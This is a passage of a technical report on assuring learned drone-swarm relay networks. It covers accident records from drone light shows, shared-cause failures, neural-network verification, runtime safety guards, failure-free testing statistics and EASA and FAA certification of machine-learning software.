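| Flight | Drones | Probable cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, December 2022 | 400 | Gust of wind | Several displaced, two fell |
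| Bath, May 2023 | 638 | Flat batteries in the controller | Several left formation, three broke arms |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | 500 | Wind above the limit | 427 lost |
| Orlando, December 2024 | 498 | Flight-path file not sent | About 48 came down |
| Durham, March 2025 | 540 | Possibly a worn motor | One fell outside the cleared area |
| Sydney, May 2026 | 1,000 | Inaccurate positions, according to the operator | 89 lost |

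Only the Durham accident appears to have been the failure of a single aircraft. Vibration corrupted one drone's height estimate, so it climbed to 196 metres, crossed the boundary and cut its motors. The operator still decided to inspect the motors on its whole fleet, since others might be just as worn.

Shared causes remove much of the benefit of spare aircraft. The mountain-road chain of five relays, with two spares that can fill any gap, is down for about 5 minutes a day if each drone works 95% of the time and they fail independently. Now suppose that each drone still works 95% of the time, but that one of the five percentage points it loses comes from something that stops all seven at once. During the other 99% of the time, each drone works with probability 0.95 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.96, and at least five of the seven are working with probability 0.998. The link therefore works for

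0.99 × 0.998 ≈ 0.988

of the time, and people are without it for about 17 minutes a day. More spares could never bring this below 14 minutes. If all five points came from a shared cause, the figure would be 72 minutes with any number of spares. An operator who recorded only how reliable each drone was would see 95% in every case, so the records also have to show which drones failed together.

Relay drones would fly much farther apart than 1.5 metres, so they would seldom collide, and a local gust might affect only one of them. Greater spacing would not protect the swarm from a missing file, a flat controller battery, or a policy that responds badly to strong wind, because every drone carries the same policy. A faulty policy may also be harder to discover than a missing file. The Orlando error showed at lift-off, but a policy might work well for weeks until the weather or radio conditions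 trigger the fault.

Safety functions can also be a shared cause of failure. If Skymagic's account is right, the Sydney drones came down because they followed their failsafe procedure. The Docklands pilot could have ordered the entire fleet home, but the drones could not avoid one another and many would probably have collided on the way. In a phone network, a rule that lands every drone at the same wind reading could prevent crashes but also cut off phone service to a whole valley within a minute.

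*Collision during swarming*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, calls the Bath test "in some respects a good news story", because the hold command worked and the drones stayed inside their boundary. It recommends one boundary that sends a drone home and a second, farther out, that switches off its motors. A falling drone is acceptable at a light show if the organisers have cleared the ground underneath, but a drone used as a base station has to fly near the people it serves, who can't be moved out of the way if they are stranded on their roofs.

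### What investigators could reconstruct

The Docklands investigators had a better record of what the crew saw than of what the drones did. The pilot recorded the control computer's screen, as the company's checklist required. The recording included sound and gave the ATSB 100 minutes of commands, warnings and conversation. Investigators also used it to note the wind speed at five-second intervals. However, a window open on the screen covered the map and hid the drones' positions once they began to move over the water. The ATSB could not establish how high they went or whether any left the exclusion zone.

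The operator could download flight logs only from the drones that had not gone underwater, which numbered at most 73 and had presumably performed best. Damoda analysed these logs and data from the control computer, and found motors at full power, drones tilted by as much as 53° and up to 397 drones out of position at the same time. Damoda had an interest in the outcome and held the pilot responsible for checking the wind, but the screen recording independently confirmed that the wind was over the limit.

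Other evidence weighed against sabotage. Security cameras showed the drones where the control map had placed them, so nobody had fed them false satellite positions. The control computer showed no unexplained commands, which made a hijacking unlikely.

In Orlando each drone stored data on a memory card, and the operator found the 7° rotation when reviewing the logs. In London the logs showed no technical fault, and the operator inferred the gust from the weather. Investigators can also lack a measurement they need even when they have plenty of other data. After a single drone crashed at Aberporth in Wales in 2025, its manufacturer concluded that a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, had probably failed. The AAIB notes that the system had recorded the commands sent to the servos but not the positions the servos reached.

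### Records for a learned policy

Investigators of a light show can compare each drone's flight with its programmed path. The Docklands software did this continuously and raised an error when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target. A learned policy has no such path. If a relay drone leaves a village, its position alone does not show whether the policy chose the move, a sensor misled it or other software overruled it. To find out, investigators would need:

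1. The exact version of the policy on every drone, including the network's weights and the code that prepares its inputs. If the policy picks actions at random from a set of probabilities, they would also need the random numbers it used.
2. Each drone's observations as the network received them, and all messages between drones, with the times at which they were sent and received, since some may have arrived late.
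3. Every intervention by a monitor, meaning a simple program that overrides the policy when the drone nears an unsafe state. The record should show what the policy chose, what command the monitor sent instead and what the aircraft then did. After Aberporth, investigators had only the command.
4. A simulator that can replay the event and test what would have happened if something had been different.

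Storing the drones' messages would take little space. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, each message contained 64 numbers and drones acted ten times a second. At four bytes per number, one drone's messages would fill about 9 megabytes an hour, so an ordinary memory card could hold weeks of them. Camera or lidar data would take far more.

Keeping the records safe is harder. At Docklands, most of the drones ended up underwater, and the control computer lost contact with almost 400 of them within 20 seconds. A relief fleet over a flood could lose its aircraft and radio links at the same time, so it would need to store data on board in a waterproof case and send a smaller copy to the ground during the flight.

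Investigators can use replay to check that the same version of the policy chooses the same actions when given the recorded observations. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or something else was controlling the drone. They can also change one thing, such as restoring a lost message, and let the simulation continue. This is much less certain, because once a simulated drone moves differently, the simulator has to generate observations that the real drone never made. Investigators would have to run each alternative many times with different winds and radio conditions, and test the simulator against the recorded part of the flight. Even then, they might not be able to trace the result to one drone.

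Investigators would also need records of the phone service, such as the state of the satellite link, the phones connected and the calls that failed. If a policy moves a drone away from a hamlet and the hamlet loses its signal, there is no wreckage, and an accident board might never hear of the case. The operator or the communications regulator would therefore have to decide to investigate.

### Finding causes and assigning fault

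The ATSB investigates to prevent further accidents. By law it does not apportion blame or provide a means of determining liability, though its reports must contain enough facts to support their findings. Other bodies can use different standards. A briefing released by the Australian Department of Infrastructure shows that both the aviation regulator (CASA) and the operator began their own inquiries after Docklands. In the United States, the regulator opened its own investigation into the Orlando accident. Both the regulator and Sky Elements took part in the NTSB's investigation. An operator can help investigators understand its equipment, but few people would want it to help decide whether it was at fault.

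The two purposes can make different facts relevant. The Docklands pilot had set the show's maximum height at 126 metres, above the 120-metre limit, and left an exclusion zone of 47 to 54 metres where the rules required at least 70. The ATSB found that neither breach contributed to the accident, but a regulator could still act on them, and they might have mattered in a compensation claim if a drone had hit someone on the jetty. The ATSB could not show that the missing wind alarm would have changed the outcome, but it recommended adding one because it could prevent another accident.

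Preventing accidents also depends on people being willing to keep honest records. The pilot's answer to the last checklist question survives because the crew were recording themselves. A crew who expected such a recording to end their careers would have a reason not to make one.

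## What proofs, tests and runtime guards can assure

Accident records help only after something has gone wrong. Before a fleet enters service, engineers can prove that its policy has certain properties, place a simple guard between the policy and the autopilot, or test the fleet long enough to establish an upper limit on its failure rate. Researchers have tried all three approaches on drones or drone software, but most of the results concern collisions and very few concern phone calls.

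### Proofs about a single aircraft

Formal verification can prove that a neural network's output has a required property for every input in a stated range, whereas a test only shows how the network responds to the inputs tried. An engineer specifies the range and the property, and a program searches for an input that breaks the property. The proof is complete if the program can show that no such input exists.

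The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, to choose a weak or strong turn left or right or to report no conflict. An early version looked up the answer in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

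Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units, which follow the rule of passing a positive number on unchanged and replacing a negative number with zero. If we knew which units were passing numbers on, the rest would be linear algebra, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. The program therefore starts with values that may break the rule for some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same unit keeps needing repair.

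The program proved in just under eight hours that 42 networks never report "no conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proving another property for 41 networks took four and a half days, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four. It also found an input for which one network contradicted the original table. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

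These proofs cover one decision at a time, but an aircraft in flight makes a new decision every second, and each turn changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters by working backwards from near-collisions to see whether any normal starting position could lead to one. Even under favourable assumptions, such as perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flew straight, they usually found a near-collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the network turned it back. A network can therefore satisfy the single-decision properties and still steer an aircraft into danger.

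Bak and Tran proved a modified system safe under narrower conditions. The modified system rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. One proof holds when the aircraft flies at about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, and another holds for one fixed pair of speeds near 200 kilometres per hour. Random testing could easily miss unsafe cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters with constant height separation contained 17 near-collisions on average, and a batch with shrinking height separation usually contained none. Even 150 million simulations of each kind missed the more extreme combinations of speeds that the backward search found.

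Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, accept that a network will make mistakes and store the corrections. They run the network on every point of a grid of possible inputs and list the points where it disagrees with the original table. The best designs got at least 97% of points right, and the list supplies the correct answer for the rest. The guarantee does not extend to inputs between the grid points.

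It also depends on having a table of correct answers, which nobody has for placing base stations.

### Proofs about several aircraft

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The winning program can handle attention layers, which the Illinois and Boeing policy uses to summarise nearby phones. The competition's new file format also lets engineers state properties that involve several networks or several copies of one network, which is needed for a swarm whose drones all carry the same policy. However, the format doesn't make those properties quick to verify.

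*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes the most relevant attempt with a swarm. The simulated drones search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and exchange short messages. The researchers approximated each drone's trained network with a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, which chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time. A standard program then calculated the probability of various events if the drones followed the trees.

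Farooq and Iqbal calculated the probability of a collision for each pair of drones and added these up, because checking the whole swarm at once would involve too many combinations. If the figures for the pairs are right, the sum can't be lower than the probability of at least one collision in the swarm.

| Drones | Pairs | Time to verify | Upper limit on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 minutes | 0.12% |
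| 5 | 10 | 52 minutes | 0.3% |
| 7 | 21 | 3 hours 46 minutes | 0.41% |
| 10 (projected) | 45 | – | about 1.35% |

The requirement was a collision probability of at most 1% per run, so the method could fail a ten-drone swarm that is safe. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. One of these was connectivity, meaning that every drone could reach every other, directly or through its neighbours. The probability that the drones stayed connected for an entire run was 94.3%, above the required 90%, so about one run in 18 included a break. This result is the closest to a measure of phone service, although the simulation has no phones or backhaul.

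The proof applies only to the trees, not to the networks that would control the drones. A tree that disagrees with its network 2.1% of the time could, in the worst case, do so at any of the 200 steps in a run. This gives an upper limit on the collision probability of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, or 420%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The researchers therefore ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions and found collisions in 0.2%. This result is reassuring, but it is statistical evidence rather than a proof, and their published comparison does not include connectivity.

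Some of the safety margin is also doubtful. The researchers estimate that the figure for each pair could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points. For the 21 pairs in a team of seven, that adds up to 1.68 points, which is more than the whole 1% allowance, although they say the total is well below it. The calculations also assume that drones start at random places across the grid, whereas a relief fleet would take off from one school playground.

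Researchers mostly do without proofs for much larger swarms. *GURU* (2026) simulated 200 aircraft with a controller that weighs a penalty for flying close together against progress. The share of simulated runs with a collision can therefore rise as the aircraft get better at their mission.

### A guard between the policy and the autopilot

Runtime assurance avoids the need to prove anything about the network. A simple program checks each command and replaces it if it would lead to danger. The standards body ASTM International describes this arrangement in its standard F3269, on safely bounding the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. The loop runs several times a second or more:

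1. The policy proposes a command, such as "fly north at 10 metres per second".
2. A monitor predicts where the drone could be over the next few seconds.
3. If the prediction is safe, a switching rule passes the command on to the autopilot. If it isn't, the rule sends a fallback command that engineers have verified, such as "brake and hover".
4. When the danger has passed, the rule gives control back to the policy. It should require a margin first, or control could flick back and forth.

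The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone needs another 5 metres.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) reports an outdoor test of a guard of this kind on eight quadrotors. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its satellite positioning. It broadcast the box by radio, and if another drone's box overlapped its own, it braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. To force collisions, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The guard prevented all 140 forced collisions,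 with an average warning of 3.2 seconds.

This is strong evidence for the basic idea, because it comes from real aircraft in wind with ordinary radios. The calculation took about five milliseconds on a small computer. In theory, the computer could handle almost 4,000 drones, but the radio network would fail long before that. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. The researchers reason that one of five consecutive messages will almost certainly arrive, since

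1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

That is correct if each message gets through or fails independently, but a ridge or a burst of interference can block five in a row. This guard raises no alarm when a drone receives nothing from a neighbour. It could treat silence as danger, but if it stopped the drone after three missed messages, each neighbour would trigger a stop about every 13 seconds with these radios.

### Keeping two drones apart

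Braking to a halt is a blunt response. A control barrier function gives a finer one, because it limits how fast a drone may approach danger. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x, such as the positions of two drones, that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The guard then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. Even if the drones use the whole allowance, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), which approaches zero without ever crossing it.

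Suppose two drones must stay at least 25 metres apart, so h is the distance between them minus 25, and α is 0.1 per second. At 125 metres apart, h is 100, and they may close at up to 10 metres per second. At 45 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, and at 25 metres they may not get any closer. If the policy's command would exceed the limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. A base station can then continue almost as planned and keep its phones connected.

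This version assumes that drones can change speed instantly. Real ones need room to brake, so a designer would include the braking distance in h. The drones also need enough power to carry out the command. In wind like that at Docklands, there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

The barrier function h can itself depend on a learned model. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) measures h in seconds instead of metres and uses a neural network to estimate the time to a collision with a hostile aircraft. Time is often a better measure of danger than distance, but the guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy.

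### What the guard does to a phone call

A runtime guard enforces only the conditions its designer specified. Landing a drone can prevent a collision but cut off every caller, so the choice of fallback matters as much to callers as the learned policy does.

| Fallback | Protection against a crash | Effect on callers |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | Good if the drone has power and the wind is moderate | Calls continue if the drone stopped within range |
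| Fly home | Good if the route is clear | Service ends unless a replacement is in position |
| Land at once | Good for other aircraft, less so for people below | Service ends or shrinks to the area around the drone |
| Follow a hand-written placement plan | None by itself | Calls continue, perhaps for fewer people |

Hovering is usually best for callers, but it drains the battery, and fixed-wing drones cannot do it. In the eight-drone test, the drones waited for an all-clear from the ground. If a relief fleet did the same and lost its link to the ground station, its drones might hover until they had to land.

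Designers can avoid some of these interruptions with a few lines of ordinary code that trigger the fallback in stages. Suppose a drone uses 2% of its battery per minute and needs five minutes to fly home. A guard designed only to prevent crashes sends it back at 10% plus a reserve. If a replacement sets off only then and takes six minutes to get into position, the village has no service for six minutes. A guard that also protects service would request the replacement at 22% plus the same reserve, so that it arrives by the time the first drone leaves.

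A barrier can also protect coverage directly, for example by keeping a drone within 2 kilometres of the village it serves. This barrier may conflict with one that keeps drones away from other aircraft. If a rescue helicopter needs the airspace over the village, there may be no command that satisfies both, so the designer has to decide in advance which one takes priority. Most people would put the helicopter first, but the operator should at least know that the calls will drop.

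A barrier for "people can call for help" is harder to write, since a drone can't detect the phones it fails to reach. It could detect a failed backhaul by monitoring its satellite link and placing a test call every minute, but it wouldn't detect a hamlet outside its range.

### Counting hours without a failure

Testing needs no model of the network or the weather, only a lot of flying. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour and independently of one another. The probability of no failure in T hours is then

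P(no failure) = e^(−λT).

A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3/T.

After T hours without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T.

The five crews in Guangxi reported 487 minutes of flight, or 8.1 hours. Even if nothing went wrong, this only shows a rate below 3 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 0.37 failures per hour, or one every 2.7 hours. The flights also followed routes drawn by people, so they provide no evidence about a learned policy. To show that a fleet has less than one failure per 10,000 hours, an operator would need about 30,000 failure-free hours. One drone flying day and night would take almost three and a half years to log that many, and the five crews would take 71 years at their pace that week in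 Guangxi. If one failure occurred, the operator would need about 47,000 hours in total.

The result also depends on several assumptions that a relief fleet could easily break:

- The test conditions have to match those in use. If only 2% of the 30,000 hours were in strong wind, they would include 600 such hours, which limits the failure rate in strong wind to one per 200 hours.
- The rate has to be constant, although motors wear out and batteries age.
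- Someone has to notice every failure, including a lost signal that leaves no wreckage.
- The hours have to be independent. Five drones that fly together for 6,000 hours collect 30,000 aircraft-hours. For a fault that brings down all five at once, they have collected only 6,000, and the limit is one failure per 2,000 hours.

Simulation can supply the hours cheaply, but the limit then applies to failures in the simulator.

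The policy must also stay the same throughout. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) point out in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* that retraining can change how a network maps all its inputs to actions. This produces a new model, which must be certified again if its use is safety-critical. A policy that learns to handle headwinds better may get worse at handovers, so hours flown with the old version don't necessarily count for the new one. If an operator retrained every month, five drones flying without a break would collect 3,600 hours per version, enough to show less than one failure per 1,200 hours.

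Engineers have good reason to keep the guard separate from the policy, because they can then retrain the network without changing the guard, the autopilot or the airframe, and the test hours for those parts can largely carry over. But a new policy may get into situations that the guard has rarely had to handle.

Phone service is much easier to test in this way than flight safety. If n calls in a row get through, the chance that a call fails is below about 3/n, so 3,000 successful calls would show a failure rate of less than one in 1,000. A few hundred volunteers could make that many calls in an afternoon drill. But one satellite outage can block hundreds of calls at once, so the operator would have to spread the test calls over many days and places.

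### A safety argument for a learned controller

None of these methods is enough by itself, so engineers combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) set out a procedure for this, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for networks that learn from labelled examples.

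Engineers using AMLAS-RL build a safety argument in six stages. They define the system's purpose and surroundings, turn its safety needs into requirements for the learned component, plan the training and tests, train the policy, verify it, and test it in the complete system. If a requirement fails, they return to an earlier stage. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples to inspect, so the third stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who might otherwise train the policy to pass those specific tests.

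In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Hit the obstacle | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 7.56% | 15.9 |
| Independent general test | 500 | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.5 |
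| Independent test, starting near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.5 |

The policy passed the general tests and failed the targeted one, so the procedure sent the engineers back to the third stage. This shows the value of having an independent team look for hard cases. But with 1,000 missions, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so both the developers' pass at 60.2% and the later failure at 57.6% could have been luck. The average of 16 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that each mission stayed under 20.

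The verification team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The published formulas swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "hit the obstacle", so one formula, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results show that the mistake is only in the text. But a verification program checks whatever formula it is given, so someone has to check by hand that the formulas state the intended requirements.

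Imrie and colleagues did not carry out the sixth stage, since the policy had failed the fifth, and they leave tests on a physical robot to future work. Their example has one vehicle and doesn't cover teammates that learn at the same time or lost messages.

### A safety argument for a swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the same York method to swarms. The researchers, from Bristol and York, were concerned with emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any single robot. Their six stages are similar to the original ones, but in the fourth, engineers design rules for individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour. They may write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or find them by evolutionary search.

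In the example, a swarm of robots stores and fetches jackets in a cloakroom at public events. The swarm as a whole must meet numerical requirements. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, robots must slow to under 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest, and one trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots. Other requirements limit how much performance may worsen when robots fail. For example, if 10% of the swarm loses communication, the increase in the number of stationary robots must stay below 10%.

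This last kind of requirement would suit a relay fleet well. An operator could demand that if one drone in ten loses contact, no village goes without service for more than five minutes. A simulation can test this only if it removes drones in mid-flight.

Some of the cloakroom's limits would be impractical to test. The swarm is allowed less than one hard collision per day, and communication faults are allowed to raise that rate by less than 0.1%. Read literally, the second limit allows one extra collision in about 1,000 days. Confirming it by the 3/T rule would take about 3,000 days without a collision.

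The researchers checked nearly all the requirements in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square, though the cloakroom is meant for events with up to 10,000 guests. They had an expert review the requirements but did not work through all six stages for a complete system. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and then addresses swarm verification. It criticises earlier approaches for not using simulation data to make their formal models accurate.

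Abeywickrama and colleagues exclude robots that learn individually and suggest using AMLAS for them. A fleet trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning would need AMLAS-RL for the policy and AERoS for the group's behaviour. The two methods would have to fit together, because training shapes the policy and the group's behaviour at the same time. Neither method's example involves aircraft or includes a requirement for anything like an emergency call.

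## Certifying aircraft that contain learned software

An aviation authority has to accept the safety case for a relay fleet, but authorities have decades of experience with hand-written software and very little with trained networks. Europe's first proposed rules for learned software do not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the simulated coordination policies. Neither does the standard that European and American engineers are writing together.

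### From requirement to code

Developers of conventional airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They start with what the aircraft must do and break it down into requirements for the software. If a relay drone must never run out of power on the way home, for example, one software requirement might be "start the return flight when the remaining energy falls to the amount needed to get home plus 20%". More detailed requirements then set out how to calculate that amount, a programmer writes the code, and testers check it against each requirement.

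Records link every requirement to its code and tests, so an inspector can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, or trace a line back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement might do something nobody wanted, so the team has to remove or justify it. The team also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If some lines never run, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

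The development assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this a team must do. It ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure does not affect safety.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a trained network breaks the chain in several places. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight. The program that runs the network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. An engineer can trace that loop to a requirement to "run the network", but can't say which of 100,000 weights makes the drone turn for home. Code coverage also stops being informative, because every input passes through the whole network and a single test can reach 100%. If a network keeps the drone over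 a village in light wind but makes it leave in strong wind, one test in light wind would cover all the code and miss the problem.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, wants developers to replace part of this tracing with "learning assurance". Developers would have to find and correct errors in the learning process, and show that the trained network meets its requirements, handles inputs that were not in its training data, and behaves the same way on the aircraft's small computer as it did on the training computers.

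### Where a relay swarm falls on EASA's scale

EASA sorts AI into levels from 0 to 3 by how much people hand over to it, as it explained to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The sublevels below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance. The relay examples are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

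| Level | Who decides | Possible use in a relay fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People; the software analyses data in the background | Cleaning up signal readings |
| 1A | People, with a clearer picture | A map of likely coverage gaps |
| 1B | People, with help in choosing | Three suggested positions for the next drone |
| 2A and 2B | The software acts, and a person can override it at any moment | Drones reposition while a pilot supervises |
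| 3A | The software, with a remote person who steps in when alerted | The fleet fills gaps itself and calls the crew if it can't |
| 3B | The software alone | The fleet keeps rearranging itself after losing contact with the ground |

A self-coordinating relay swarm would usually be at level 3. In the Illinois and Boeing simulation, each drone chose an action ten times a second, far too often for anyone to review. Giving a pilot a button that stops the whole fleet would make the swarm level 2 only if the pilot could notice a bad decision in time and correct it. The Docklands pilot had such a button and still lost most of the fleet. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough by itself.

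The level can change during a flight. If a fleet at level 2 or 3A loses its link to the ground and keeps making decisions, it is at level 3B from then on. A designer could avoid this by having the drones hold the last positions a person approved until their batteries run low.

The same policy could also run at level 1B. A ground computer would suggest new positions every ten minutes, and a dispatcher would accept or reject them. The fleet would react more slowly to a failed relay, but a ten-minute interval is short enough for choosing which village to serve next.

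EASA also scales its demands by criticality, which largely leaves out the phone service. Engineers set the DAL by the harm that a failure could do to the aircraft, anyone on board and people it might hit. They do not normally consider a missed call for an ambulance. If a verified guard keeps the drones apart, a policy that chooses waypoints might therefore get a low DAL, even though it decides whether the hamlet has a signal. EASA's framework also includes an ethics assessment, which covers fairness and public confidence. Questions about the hamlet would fit naturally there, but the assessment was not designed to test a phone network.

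### The first European proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning: supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in examples without them. EASA left reinforcement learning for later, so a self-coordinating swarm is outside the proposal because of both its level and the way it learns.

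EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would also forbid learning in service. A developer would retrain the network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change. Most of the simulated relay policies fit this rule because their weights don't change after training. The rule would exclude the South Korean controller that learned the best height for its phone signal during the flight.

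The public could comment until March 2026. In September EASA had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It had also not published the second proposal it had promised for 2026, which would apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the 2024 edition of the agency's guidance, which covers only levels 1 and 2. The second proposal may therefore do little to help certify a learned swarm.

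In the meantime, EASA deals with projects individually. After applicants proposed building neural networks into their systems, it issued a special condition for small aeroplanes, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires applicants to meet the objectives in EASA's guidance for level 1. At first, EASA will accept only supervised learning done before the flight, and no machine learning at DAL A or B. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might be for a system that warns pilots they may run off the end of the runway, and then for one that detects other aircraft.

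### What the June 2026 draft would mean for a developer

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA (2026)). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and level 3 AI, including operations in which the person responsible is far away or absent. The 239-page document is not binding. EASA says developers can act on its objectives, but that these are not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

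EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a trained system, so it requires developers to define an operational design domain, the limited conditions within which the system is meant and shown to work. mefby reports that EASA treats this as a "proxy" for tracing an output to a rule. The developer instead shows that the output occurred under conditions the system can handle.

For a relay policy, even a modest domain is large. Suppose a developer divides wind, terrain, lost messages and demand into four bands each, and wants the fleet to work with anything from three to seven drones. That makes

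4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,280

combinations. A simulator can run each one hundreds of times. A single half-hour flight in each would take 640 hours, or 80 eight-hour days, and most of the strong-wind flights would have to wait for the right weather.

The developer also has to show that the training material is correct, complete and representative. In reinforcement learning that material consists of simulated scenarios, so the developer needs evidence that the simulator represents real conditions. The Illinois and Boeing policy was trained without hills or the loss of a drone in flight, so its operating domain would have to exclude both. The developer would also need to justify the reward used in training.

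EASA's process for developing learned software is shaped like a W. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming back up the other. EASA adds another V before it, in which the team prepares the scenarios, trains the network and verifies it. In the original V, the team then installs the finished network on the aircraft's computer and tests it there.

For level 3, the draft includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a person. A runtime guard is a partial example, because a guard against collisions checks distances, while an attentive person would also notice that no calls had come from a village for an hour.

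Credit for a "net safety benefit" is another idea that might help a relay developer. If a system clearly makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A relay operator could argue that phone service saves lives, if EASA would count people saved by a phone call. But a fleet with positions planned by hand also provides phone service, so the learned policy deserves credit only for the extra people it reaches.

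The other idea is "shadow operation", in which a system runs during real missions without controlling anything. While flying their own routes, the crews in Guangxi could have recorded where a policy would have sent each E40H. This would cost little and expose any absurd choices, but it couldn't show how many phones would have connected in a village where no drone went.

### The joint standard and the American approach

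Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has worked on a standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard applies to drones as well. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation the committee gave to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the flight, at development assurance level (DAL) C or lower.

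The first SAE ballot on the standard produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the standard's gaps in covering reinforcement learning has a target date of 30 June 2027. Only a later edition of the standard would set out how to assure a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

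The FAA has no general rules for learned software. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide and records the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, which used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The FAA agreed with the company on how this material could show compliance. Both sides had deliberately picked an easy case, at DAL D, since the pilot makes the decision and can ignore a poor recommendation.

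The Collins network also replaced a slow conventional calculation, so its developers could compare the network's answers with those from the calculation. Developers of relay policies usually have no such answers, which makes it hard to apply one of the FAA's criteria, how closely a network's output matches the expected output. Another criterion is how much the output changes after a small change in the input. Developers can easily test this by moving one simulated phone ten metres and checking whether the whole fleet rearranges itself.

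The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the resulting network. This concern is fair for reinforcement learning, because the same training process can produce better or worse policies depending on the random numbers it starts from. But tests of the finished network can miss rare failures, so a developer needs evidence about both the process and the network.

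### How the EU AI Act applies

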